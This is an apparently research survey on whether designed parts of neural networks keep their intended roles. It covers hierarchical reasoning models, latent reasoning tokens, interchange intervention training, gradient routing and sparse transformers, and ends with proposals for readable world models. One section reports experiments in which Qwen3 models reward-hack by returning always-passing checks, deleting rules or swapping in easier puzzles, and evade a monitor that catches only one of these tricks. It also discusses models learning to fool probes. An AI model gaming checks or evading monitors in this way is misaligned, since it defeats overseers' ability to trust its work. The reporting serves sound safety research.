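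Other comparisons also indicate that the two levels aren't essential. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained four alternatives of about the same size on very hard Sudokus. Two transformers that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4 and 48.4 percent of the test puzzles, and the better one slightly outperformed the HRM. A transformer that processed each puzzle only once solved 0.4 percent. These are the best results from several points in training, and the top network's score fell from 51.4 to 25.4 percent after two more passes through the data. The comparison may therefore overstate how well the single-state networks perform, but repeated updates were clearly needed.

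In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) kept both states and compared separate modules for the two levels with a single shared module, using the same total number of parameters. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, and the two performed nearly identically on arithmetic puzzles.

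The training method had a much larger effect. In the arithmetic puzzles, the network had to fill in missing operators so that an expression gave a certain result. Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the architecture and the computation the same and changed only which of the repeated updates received a training signal. One arrangement reached 99.6 percent accuracy on results in the range seen in training and 17.9 percent on larger ones. Another, with the same number of updates receiving a signal, reached 96.3 and 71.2 percent. Both networks could express the same solutions, so the difference in accuracy comes from inductive bias alone.

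### What the two states hold

The two states might still do the jobs Wang and colleagues gave them, even if a network can manage without the division. Rodrigues and Kang tested this on two released HRMs, one trained on Sudoku and the other on 30-by-30 mazes. They set a state to zero or replaced it with the same state from a different puzzle. The table shows the resulting drop, in percentage points, in correctly filled Sudoku cells (normally about 80 percent) and in valid maze paths from start to goal (normally about 93 percent).

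| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every round | 19.3 | 19.3 | 32.5 | 8.5 |
| Zero in the last round only | 26.0 | 1.0 or less | 38.5 | 4.5 or less |
| From another puzzle, fifth round | 60.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.2 |
| From another puzzle, last round | 66.7 | 0.1 | 26 | 43–56 |

In Sudoku, the slow state contains the partial solution. Replacing it with the slow state from another puzzle pushes the output toward that puzzle's numbers, and even some of the given cells come out wrong. If the slow state stops updating near the start, performance drops by 9.1 points. The drop is smaller the later the updates stop, as expected if the solution improves gradually. The fast state behaves like scratch paper, since replacing or erasing it in a single round makes almost no difference.

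The maze model carries the unfinished route more in the state of its fast module, which was meant for details, than in that of its slow module. Such a route is about as close to a plan as anything in these tasks. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze ruins about half of the paths, but replacing the slow state the same way does almost no harm until the last round, when the network reads its answer from that state.

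Replacing the fast state revealed this, but erasing it did not. Zeroing it in one round caused a loss of at most 4.5 points, probably because the network can rebuild a missing route from the slow state and the maze, whereas a wrong route misleads it. In both tasks, zeroing the slow state only in the last round did more damage than zeroing it in every round, so the losses don't measure how much each state contributes. Rodrigues and Kang also studied only one model for each task. The two models may differ because of the tasks, or because the two training runs happened to divide the work between the states differently.

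They also trained linear probes on the states. After the last round, a probe could tell with about 88 percent accuracy whether a number broke the rule for its row, column or box, and it did equally well from the slow and the fast state. To test whether the network used this information, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction w that the probe relied on:

z ← z − (z·w)w

Because w has length 1, the new state has no component along w, and everything at right angles to w stays the same. Removing the component along w changed the answers no more than removing a random direction did.

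Despite this result, the network may still use information about its own rule violations. It could store that information along several directions, so removing one would leave the rest. Some of the probes may also have found very little. A probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5 percent on the slow state, but about 80 percent of cells were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well.

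Sparse autoencoder features did not isolate the mechanism either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread widely across each state. They also mention another possible explanation, that a feature's activity is a poor indicator of whether it matters.

The clearest evidence that the two modules are not interchangeable comes from a language model. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, trained a model with 1.78 billion parameters and an HRM-style design, in which three fast updates precede each of two slow ones. Without retraining it, they changed the number of updates and tested it on school mathematics problems:

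| Slow updates | Fast updates before each slow one | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 86.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 84.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5% |

The total number of updates can't explain this, because the fourth and last rows both have 12. The model clearly uses the slow module, but the test doesn't show that the module plans. The model reads its output from the slow state and always had exactly two slow updates in training, so a third would produce a state that the rest of the network had not been trained on. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues likewise conclude only that this one model had become specialized to two slow updates.

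### Hidden reasoning steps in language models

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Writing takes time, and each written token can hold only a little of the information inside the network. Some designers therefore let the model reason in hidden steps. The model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. After a fixed number of these vectors, often called latent tokens, it returns to ordinary text and answers.

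The best-known version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Its training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent tokens, one at a time, until no written steps are left. Another version, CODI, trains the model to match some of the internal values of a model that reasons in writing. In both, a latent token is meant to carry out a reasoning step. Some researchers also proposed that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once, which would let the model search many paths in parallel.

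Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut by swapping reasoning between questions. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, then tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. When the models received another question's written reasoning, between 53 and 75 percent of their answers changed. Accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 70.5 to 23.7 percent for Falcon 3 7B. When the models received another question's latent tokens, only 8 to 23 percent of answers changed. Accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent for Llama and from 74.4 to 71.0 percent for Falcon.

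Zhang and colleagues call the latent tokens placeholders. That seems right for this test, but the models had learned to use latent tokens on logic puzzles. Many MMLU questions depend mainly on knowledge, and hidden reasoning helps little if the model already knows the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, avoided this mismatch by testing each model on the task it was trained for. They trained GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with both Coconut and CODI, using six latent tokens per question. They then ended the latent reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the tasks for which researchers had proposed the parallel search, the models almost never needed any latent tokens to reach their usual answer. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47 and 98 percent of their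 reasoning tokens.

Coconut's apparent advantage on those puzzles came from an unfair comparison. On the harder set, GPT-2 scored 98 percent with Coconut and 76 percent when trained to answer immediately, but only the Coconut model had trained on worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent reasoning then did no better than an immediate answer, and CODI's scored within 0.4 points of one. As with the HRM's extra rounds, the benefit came from training with the steps rather than from taking them when answering.

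### Hidden steps that do affect the answer

On school mathematics problems, by contrast, all of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models needed at least some of their latent tokens, and the tokens often contained the expected steps. One problem asked for the total time spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the latent tokens with the model's vocabulary, the top match was "30" for one token, "40" for a later one and "70" for the last. They found a complete correct solution in this form for up to 65 to 93 percent of the problems a model got right, depending on the model, and less often when the answer was wrong.

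Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, confirmed that latent reasoning steps affect the answer. They set one of six latent tokens to zero and let the computation continue. This changed roughly 10 to 20 percent of answers on school mathematics in several models, and sometimes more, but mostly fewer than 10 percent on commonsense questions. The effect was often largest for the middle steps and smaller in stronger models. Changing one step tended to affect much later steps directly, bypassing those in between, whereas in written reasoning each step mainly influenced the next. The latent tokens are therefore not simply a compressed written argument.

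A model can depend on hidden steps that don't improve its performance. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models that could answer in any of the three ways, latent reasoning scored higher on arithmetic than answering immediately by 5.9 points in one case and 0.9 in another, and slightly lower in the other two. Interrupting a model halfway through its usual procedure can change its answer even if it has also been trained on another procedure that works equally well.

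### Giving hidden steps something to add

Visual models make it easier to study why a model doesn't use a hidden step, because researchers can control what that step is supposed to show. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) examined four recent models that answer questions about images. Each model produces latent tokens that are meant to work like a mental picture, usually an enlarged view of the important part of the image. The researchers replaced these tokens with zeros, random noise or part of an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model, on two tests of visual detail and spatial reasoning, at least one of these replacements kept accuracy within two points of normal.

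Some replacements did lower scores. On a third test, one version of the Monet model fell from 76 to 41 percent when zeros replaced its tokens, but scored 78 percent when it skipped them. The damage therefore came from the strange input, not from losing useful information. Poor token quality doesn't explain why the tokens went unused, because the models improved very little when they received the correct ones.

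In training, the latent tokens had shown a part of the image that the model could already see in full. To test whether this was the cause, Viveiros and colleagues trained one of the models, LanteRn, on two other kinds of data. In one, they covered the important part of the image, so only the latent tokens showed it. In the other, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to a new shape. Here the latent tokens showed the rotation. The last column gives the results for a model trained with empty tokens from the start.

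| Training data | Correct latent tokens | Noise instead | Trained with empty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Important part covered | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Rotated shapes (guessing gives 25%) | 86% | 26% | 34% |

The model relied on its latent tokens once they contained something it could not easily get elsewhere. The architecture was the same in all three cases, so the disuse was due to the ordinary data rather than the architecture.

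But the model solved only 33 percent of the rotation problems when it used latent tokens it had produced itself, about the same as the model with empty tokens. Its own tokens were nearly identical across problems and bore little resemblance to the correct ones. A designer who wants the model to imagine a rotation has to make the latent tokens useful for solving the problem and also get the model to produce the right ones, and the data achieved only the first.

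### Written reasoning after the answer has settled

Models also continue their written reasoning after it has stopped changing their answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once, to record how the answer changed. They tested four Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of effort. The ranges in the table cover all six setups.

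| Task | Questions whose answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Numerical answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

The reported share of reasoning that comes after the model last changes its answer is about half, although a plain average of the figures is closer to 42 percent. The shares must leave out questions whose answer never changed, since all the reasoning on those comes after the model has its answer. On three much harder sets of questions, the share ranged from 32 to 67 percent.

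On numerical problems, between 69 and 92 percent of the answers changed during the reasoning, so an immediate answer would often have been different. The last change can also be identified only afterward. Checking an answer that might be wrong is useful even if the check finds no mistake. For these reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that half of all written reasoning is useless.

Datta and colleagues used a probe on the model's internal values to try to predict when it should stop reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. Saving 1,000 tokens on numerical problems lowered accuracy by roughly 4 percent. Much of the later text can therefore be cut with little loss, but some of it was still correcting answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, exchanging the reasoning changed more than half of the answers, which shows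 that written steps can also strongly influence an answer.

### Planning without a planner

Training can also produce a procedure that no part was built for. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so the player has to think ahead. Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves. This agent had neither; it consisted of standard convolutional and LSTM components and learned by trial and error from rewards.

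The agent nevertheless behaved as if it planned. It solved unfamiliar levels, and more of them when it had extra time to compute before moving. It also outperformed agents whose architectures were designed to encourage planning.

Good play alone doesn't prove that the agent forms plans, since it could have learned a large collection of reactions to familiar positions. In 2025, Bush and colleagues probed an agent of this type and found information about where it would later move and push the boxes. They watched these plans develop as the network computed. They then altered the plans directly, and the agent's behavior changed to match. This step failed for the HRM's rule violations, where removing what the probe had found made no particular difference.

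The agent's architecture still mattered, because repeating its computation several times before each move gives it room to improve a plan. But the task, Sokoban, probably mattered at least as much. A Sokoban player who never looks ahead soon gets stuck, whereas a sentence-pair network could do well with random trees, and most visual models could answer without a mental picture. The agent had no built-in planner to inspect, so researchers had to find the plans in the trained network before they could read them.

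## What makes a learner keep to the intended use, and at what cost?

Training on suitable data made a visual model depend on its latent tokens but did not teach it to produce the right ones. If the designer knows what a part of the model should contain, the most direct remedy is to train that part on those contents.

### Labels on the middle value

Supervising an intermediate value means adding its error to the training objective, as concept bottleneck models do. This is enough for the apple network, because everything passes through h. The four-parameter network with a memory has a second path to the output, so labels on m can make it hold x₁ perfectly while u stays at zero, leaving m unused. Labels can make a part hold the intended value, but they don't make the rest of the network use it. They also don't stop the part from carrying extra information, which is why concept bottlenecks leak.

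### Swapping values during training

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned the patching test into a training method, interchange intervention training. The designer first writes a small program that solves the task through named variables, and decides which part of the network should hold each variable. Training then repeats these steps:

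1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the value of the chosen part.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that part's value with the saved one.
3. Make the same replacement in the program and note its answer.
4. Adjust the network so that its answer matches the program's.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

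h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂

h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The designer means h₁ to stand for the first input and h₂ for the second, but each also contains a little of the other input, and the network needs those small amounts. Take h₁ from the input (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and insert it while the network processes (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. Both variables now stand for "true", but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. One training step on a failed swap raised the main weights slightly and repaired all six.

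If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the network provably responds to these swaps exactly as the program does. In practice, researchers test only a sample of pairs. *PLOT* (2026), which uses the same kind of swap to locate variables in networks, notes that a high score on the tested pairs does not establish an exact match.

The guarantee also does not determine how the layer encodes its value. In the apple network, suppose we insert the h from 5 boxes while the network processes 10. The program's answer is 30, and the network's is a·b·5, which is also 30 whenever a·b = 6. Swaps therefore can't distinguish a layer that holds the number of bags from one that holds the number of boxes, but a label can. In the memory network, a swap exposes a memory that goes unused, while a label on its contents does not. The two methods correct different faults, so it makes sense to combine them.

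Geiger and colleagues compared them on a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top left digit selects which of the other three is the answer. Each quarter of an early layer in an image network was supposed to hold the digit in the matching quarter of the image. Some digits appeared in certain positions only in the test, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right.

| Training | Correct answers in the test | Swaps with the right result in the test |
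|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Labels on the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps and labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| New images made by exchanging quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The successful swaps did better than labels here mostly because they created new combinations of digit and position. The labels had the same gaps as the images, so the network never received a label for a 2 at the top right. The successful swaps could fill that gap by moving the code for a 2 from the top left to the top right. Swaps within one position failed as badly as labels did, and exchanging parts of the images themselves worked nearly as well as the successful swaps.

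Their test with BERT, a pretrained language model, gives better evidence that swaps change how a network computes. BERT had to decide how two sentences were logically related, and the program computed the relation between two phrases as an intermediate step. After training on recombined sentences, BERT's answers were perfect, but few swaps had the right result. With interchange intervention training, both the answers and the swap results were correct close to 100 percent of the time.

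The method worked less well on navigation commands that required movement in a new direction, where it scored 0.3 percent alone and 14.7 percent with labels. The designer also has to choose the right place for each variable. In the image network, layers near the output didn't work, whereas in BERT the early layers gave lower accuracy than those from the sixth onward. The larger obstacle is that somebody has to know the right computation beforehand. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) presents this requirement as its main contrast with interchange intervention training. Its learner instead discovers the roles of parts from the effects of interventions. *CAuSE* (2025) reuses the swap loss where the target is available, tying a model that writes explanations to the existing classifier it has to explain.

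### Choosing which parts learn from which data

Gradient routing requires much less knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, label some of the training examples and assign each label to a part of the network. The network processes every example as usual. When the error signal travels back from a labeled example, a mask of zeros blocks it everywhere except in the assigned part:

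change in a parameter = −(step size) × (mask, 0 or 1) × (slope)

The designer chooses which part of the network should learn something, and gradient descent still determines how. After training, the designer can delete that part to remove what it learned.

In a first test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then rebuilt the images. Cloud and colleagues sent the training signal from digits 0–4 to the top half of the code and the signal from 5–9 to the bottom half, and they penalized large values in the code. A second decoder that received only the bottom half could rebuild 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation isn't automatic, because a network trained on only one set of digits can also compress the other set quite well.

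The labels don't have to cover every related example. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal vectors. Afterward, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once the chosen part of the network has learned something useful for related examples, it also helps predict the unlabeled ones. This reduces the error on those examples, so there is less error left to train the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

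In their largest test, the model came to rely on the virology neurons for ordinary text too, which is a serious drawback. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and some on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for web text, so some of the separation was real.

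In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switched the assigned part off while the model trained on some of the ordinary data, so that the rest learned to work without it. They masked the parameters' gradients rather than the signal passing through the network, which disturbs the other parts less. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. Matching the general performance of an ordinary model took 5 to 6 percent more computation. After they deleted the assigned part, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as a model that had never received articles on biology or related subjects. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 50.

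A smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories measured how much Spanish reached the wrong parameters when a fifth of the Spanish text had no label. The rest of the network learned about as much from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary network would learn from 965,000, less than 1 percent as many. The proportion fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added one small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. An operator can switch the modules on or off for different users, so one training run replaces five runs on differently filtered data. The results stayed close to those of filtering across the range of model sizes.

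With complete labels, routing wasn't needed to get this result, since small add-on modules trained afterward on a frozen model did about as well. Routing did better when only half of the data had labels. In that case, after the deletion, the routed model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for both filtering and the add-on modules. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. No method can cleanly separate two abilities that depend on the same knowledge.

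### Working with gradient descent or against it

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, argued in early 2026 that methods like these succeed only if they don't work against gradient descent. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split each update into labeled directions, some for mathematics and some for pirate talk. The designer could then remove a pirate direction from every update, as Rodrigues and Kang removed a probe's direction from the HRM's states. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because pirate talk still lowers the training loss, so the model learns to produce it another way.

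A toy model shows why. Suppose the amount of pirate talk is p + q, where p comes from the direction the designer knows and q comes from any other way to produce it. Both start at zero, and fitting the training texts requires a total of 2. If the designer blocks all changes to p, gradient descent removes the error by raising q to 2.

Now suppose p is a spare part that the designer will delete. If every pirate text has a label and changes only p, then p rises to 2 and q doesn't change, because no error remains. Deleting p removes all of the pirate talk. If only half of the texts have labels, the other half change p and q equally, so p grows twice as fast as q and they end at about 1.33 and 0.67. Deleting p then leaves a third of the pirate talk. Filtering out the labeled half instead would leave all of it, because training on the remaining texts would still raise the total of p and q to 2.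 Routing works better than blocking because the growth in p reduces the error that would otherwise change q.

Several experiments support Goodfire's claim. The clearest one is about reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both a solution and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by returning a check that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first of these.

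When the researchers subtracted reward for detected cheating, the model stopped returning empty checks and instead removed the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. In the routed version, the reward stayed the same, but attempts that the monitor flagged updated only a set of spare neurons. With those neurons in place, the model returned empty checks in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted them, it hardly cheated in any way, and its puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model with the same spare neurons but no routing still cheated about 22 percent of the time after its spare neurons were deleted.

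In this test, the model probably never tried the other kinds of cheating because the first kind already earned the full reward. That can't fully explain why routing worked, since it also worked in some smaller tests where the model kept using undetectable tricks throughout training. Absorption might explain those results, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they didn't see the two kinds of example clearly favor different parameters.

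The experiments used tasks chosen because penalties fail on them, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in general. Routing often led to worse task performance than a penalty did. Useful skills can end up in the spare neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed, and a model that learns only to cheat never produces a correct solution to learn from. The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. When instructed to cheat, the routed model never did, while the version without routing cheated on roughly 80 percent of tasks. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating. Each result came from a single training run.

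*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) found learners compensating for a different kind of imposed structure. The researchers added gates to a model with 1.7 billion parameters to control which earlier words it could use. With the model frozen, learned gates gave a perplexity of 10.71 and random gates 42.26. As more of the model was free to adapt, the advantage of the learned gates shrank. A designer who installed good gates and let the whole model train might therefore gain little from them. (The "absorption" in this title means that the model adapts to the gates, which is a problem for the designer, while in gradient routing it helps.)

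Goodfire reports using a probe for false statements as a source of reward, with the probe run on a frozen copy of the model being trained. False statements became rarer over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Researchers generally expect a model to learn to fool a probe if it is penalized whenever the probe detects something unwanted, so this case seems to be an exception. The probe probably kept working because it never receives the trained model's internal values. The model can't improve its score by rearranging those values, so it has to change what it writes.

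This result makes "don't fight gradient descent" harder to apply as a rule. The probe pushes against something training produced, yet Goodfire counts it among the methods that don't fight. If every method that works counts as cooperating, a designer can't use the principle to predict which methods will work. The essay also reports no measurements for the pirate example. A narrower version of the principle has better support. If the objective still rewards a behavior and the learner can express it in more than one way, blocking one of those ways is unlikely to remove the behavior.

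### Transformers with very few connections

A designer can also limit the ways a learner can represent anything. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

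For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

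Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

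Sparsity makes a network easier to read, but it doesn't enforce any particular use. The network that prices apples at 1 and pears at 2 can keep the two counts in separate neurons, as intended, with two weights in the first layer and two in the second. Storing their sum and difference takes six weights, so a limit of four rules that out. But the limit still allows a single neuron that computes apples + 2 × pears, which needs only three weights in total and doesn't keep the counts separate.

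Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. They suggest training sparse models alongside ordinary ones to help explain the ordinary models without changing them.

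### Groups of neurons that compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, let groups of neurons divide up the work without any labels for the groups. They split a layer into, for example, four groups. For each image, the group with the strongest total activity stays on and the others output zero, so only that group learns from the classification error. The objective contains an extra term:

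routing loss = (average uncertainty about the group for one image) − (uncertainty about the group over the whole batch)

The loss is lowest, at 0 − ln 4 or about −1.39, when each image clearly selects one group and the groups get equal shares. It is 0 if every image selects the same group, and also if every image activates all four groups equally (1.39 − 1.39), so balance alone is not enough. The same is true of the experts in language models, for which *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proposes grouping examples whose training signals are compatible. Groups that divided the images by brightness could also reach the lowest routing loss, so only the classification error favors a useful division.

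On photographs from 100 classes, the competing network was 57.8 percent accurate and an ordinary one was 58.8 percent accurate. Its selected group was far more informative about the class, with mutual information of 0.65 compared with 0.04, out of a maximum of 1.39. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

Deleting groups gave weaker evidence that competition makes them specialize. In the layer used for the main comparison, deleting a group reduced accuracy on its own classes by 11.0 points more than on the others, compared with 10.6 points in an ordinary network divided in the same way. In the next layer, the difference was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without it. So competition can make a group's activity a much better guide to the class without making the effect of deleting the group much more specific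 to its classes. Competition in the earliest of the three layers also reduced accuracy, probably because the features there are useful for every class.

The groups have to compete during training. When all four stayed on during training and only one was left on in the test, accuracy was poor because the groups had come to depend on one another. But a structure doesn't always need competition to take on its role. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) studied a language model in which four modules write to a shared workspace. The workspace still affected answers when fixed, equal weights replaced the learned competition. Transplanting its first three writes into another run gave the predicted answer in 341 to 365 of 512 cases, about the same as with competition. Learned competition had only concentrated the information in one of the writes.

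### What the designer has to know

Constraints such as weight sparsity, narrow connections between modules, binary concept values and better padding can limit which solutions the learner is able to express. Extra training terms change which solutions score well. Gradient routing controls which parts of the learner change during training, without changing which solutions it can express or how they score.

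| Method | What it fixes | What the designer must know | Largest test described here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on intermediate values | what the objective rewards | the right value for each labeled example | BERT | collecting labels |
| Interchange intervention training (Geiger and colleagues) | what the objective rewards | a program for the task, and where each variable belongs | BERT | a second run for each example |
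| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues and successors) | which parts receive updates | which data belong to which part | 5 billion parameters from scratch, 32 billion in later training | somewhat worse general performance |
| Weight sparsity (Gao and colleagues) | what the network can express | nothing about the values | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
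| Competition (Rossigneux and Haroun) | what the objective rewards, and which group runs and learns | only the number of groups | small image networks | about one point of accuracy |

Only labels and interchange intervention training specify what an internal value should mean or do, and both require someone to know this in advance. That is easy for a puzzle with four digits. Nobody can write a program that computes what a large language model computes, though a designer might be able to write one for a narrow part of the task. Swapping internal values has worked on larger language models for analysis after training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used swaps to look for a simple algorithm inside Alpaca, but did not train the model to follow one.

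Gradient routing has scaled furthest because it requires so little knowledge. A developer has to recognize a text about virology, but doesn't have to know how a model should represent a virus. For the same reason, it can't give the developer a virology module with readable contents. The module may use any encoding for what it learns, though the developer can still delete it without understanding it.

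## What does this mean for proposals to build safer AI from designed parts?

Some safety proposals require someone to read a goal, a forecast or a truthful answer from a designed part. These proposals fail if training gives the part a different meaning than intended, even if the part can be deleted.

### A world model that people can read

An AI system's world model is the part that represents the world's current state and predicts how it will change. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that if people could read and edit this part alone, they could align the system even if its plans and goals remained opaque. For example, they would find the variable for a diamond, rather than for an image of one, and write a goal about that variable. They could then discard the rest of the system and train a new decision-making part on the goal,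 or write one by hand.

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building such a world model with no agent attached. The model would be symbolic, and understanding it would be like reading a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. People could consult it for knowledge they lack, including how to align more powerful systems.

In the quantum chemistry example, the designer decided in advance what every part of the state meant, but the plan failed because the simulated atoms formed a computer. Ruthenis's agenda assigns no meanings in advance and specifies only a language that people can read, such as Python, and a preference for the shortest program that reproduces a large and varied dataset without loss.

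Human understanding gives one reason to expect a well-organized result. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand the body by dividing it into organs, tissues and cells. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this structure, meaning that once we know the high-level state of a system, we learn little more about one low-level part by studying another.

Compression should then produce the same structure, because the shortest description stores shared information only once. Suppose a data set has 1,000 photographs of one building. The building's shape takes a million bits to describe, and each photograph's viewpoint and lighting take 10,000. Describing every photograph separately takes 1.01 billion bits, while describing the shape once and then the viewpoint and lighting of each photograph takes 11 million. The shorter description also has a separate part for the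 building's shape.

Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the shortest program would begin by defining a better one. Ruthenis expects people to be able to follow even that definition, because the shortest version would build the new language through a series of simple steps. Including an opaque neural network would make the program much longer, since it would have to list every parameter.

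However, short programs are often hard to read. A few easily understood lines of Python can define a language with a single instruction that can express any computation, but programs in that language are hard to understand. Python is Turing-complete, so choosing it excludes no solution. The agenda anticipates some "code-golfing" (shortening code at the expense of clarity) and leaves it to later practical work. The plan depends on the world's structure making the shortest program a readable one, and the agenda supports this with theory and the example of humans rather than experiments.

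Finding the program is another difficulty. Ruthenis argues that making the program readable adds only a fixed amount to its length, because any Turing-complete language can interpret any other. But this doesn't limit the work needed to find the program. In Ruthenis's view, earlier attempts to learn symbolic models failed because symbolic structures are hard to search. The agenda therefore requires only the final result to be symbolic and leaves the search method open.

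Some of the intermediate problems are also circular. To learn an abstraction, the method needs many samples of the same structure. To collect them, it has to recognize the structure in different places, as when a moving pattern in Conway's Game of Life passes from one set of squares to another. But recognizing it requires already having the abstraction. In September 2025, Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to assemble the samples, and optimistically estimated that the whole project would take three to five years.

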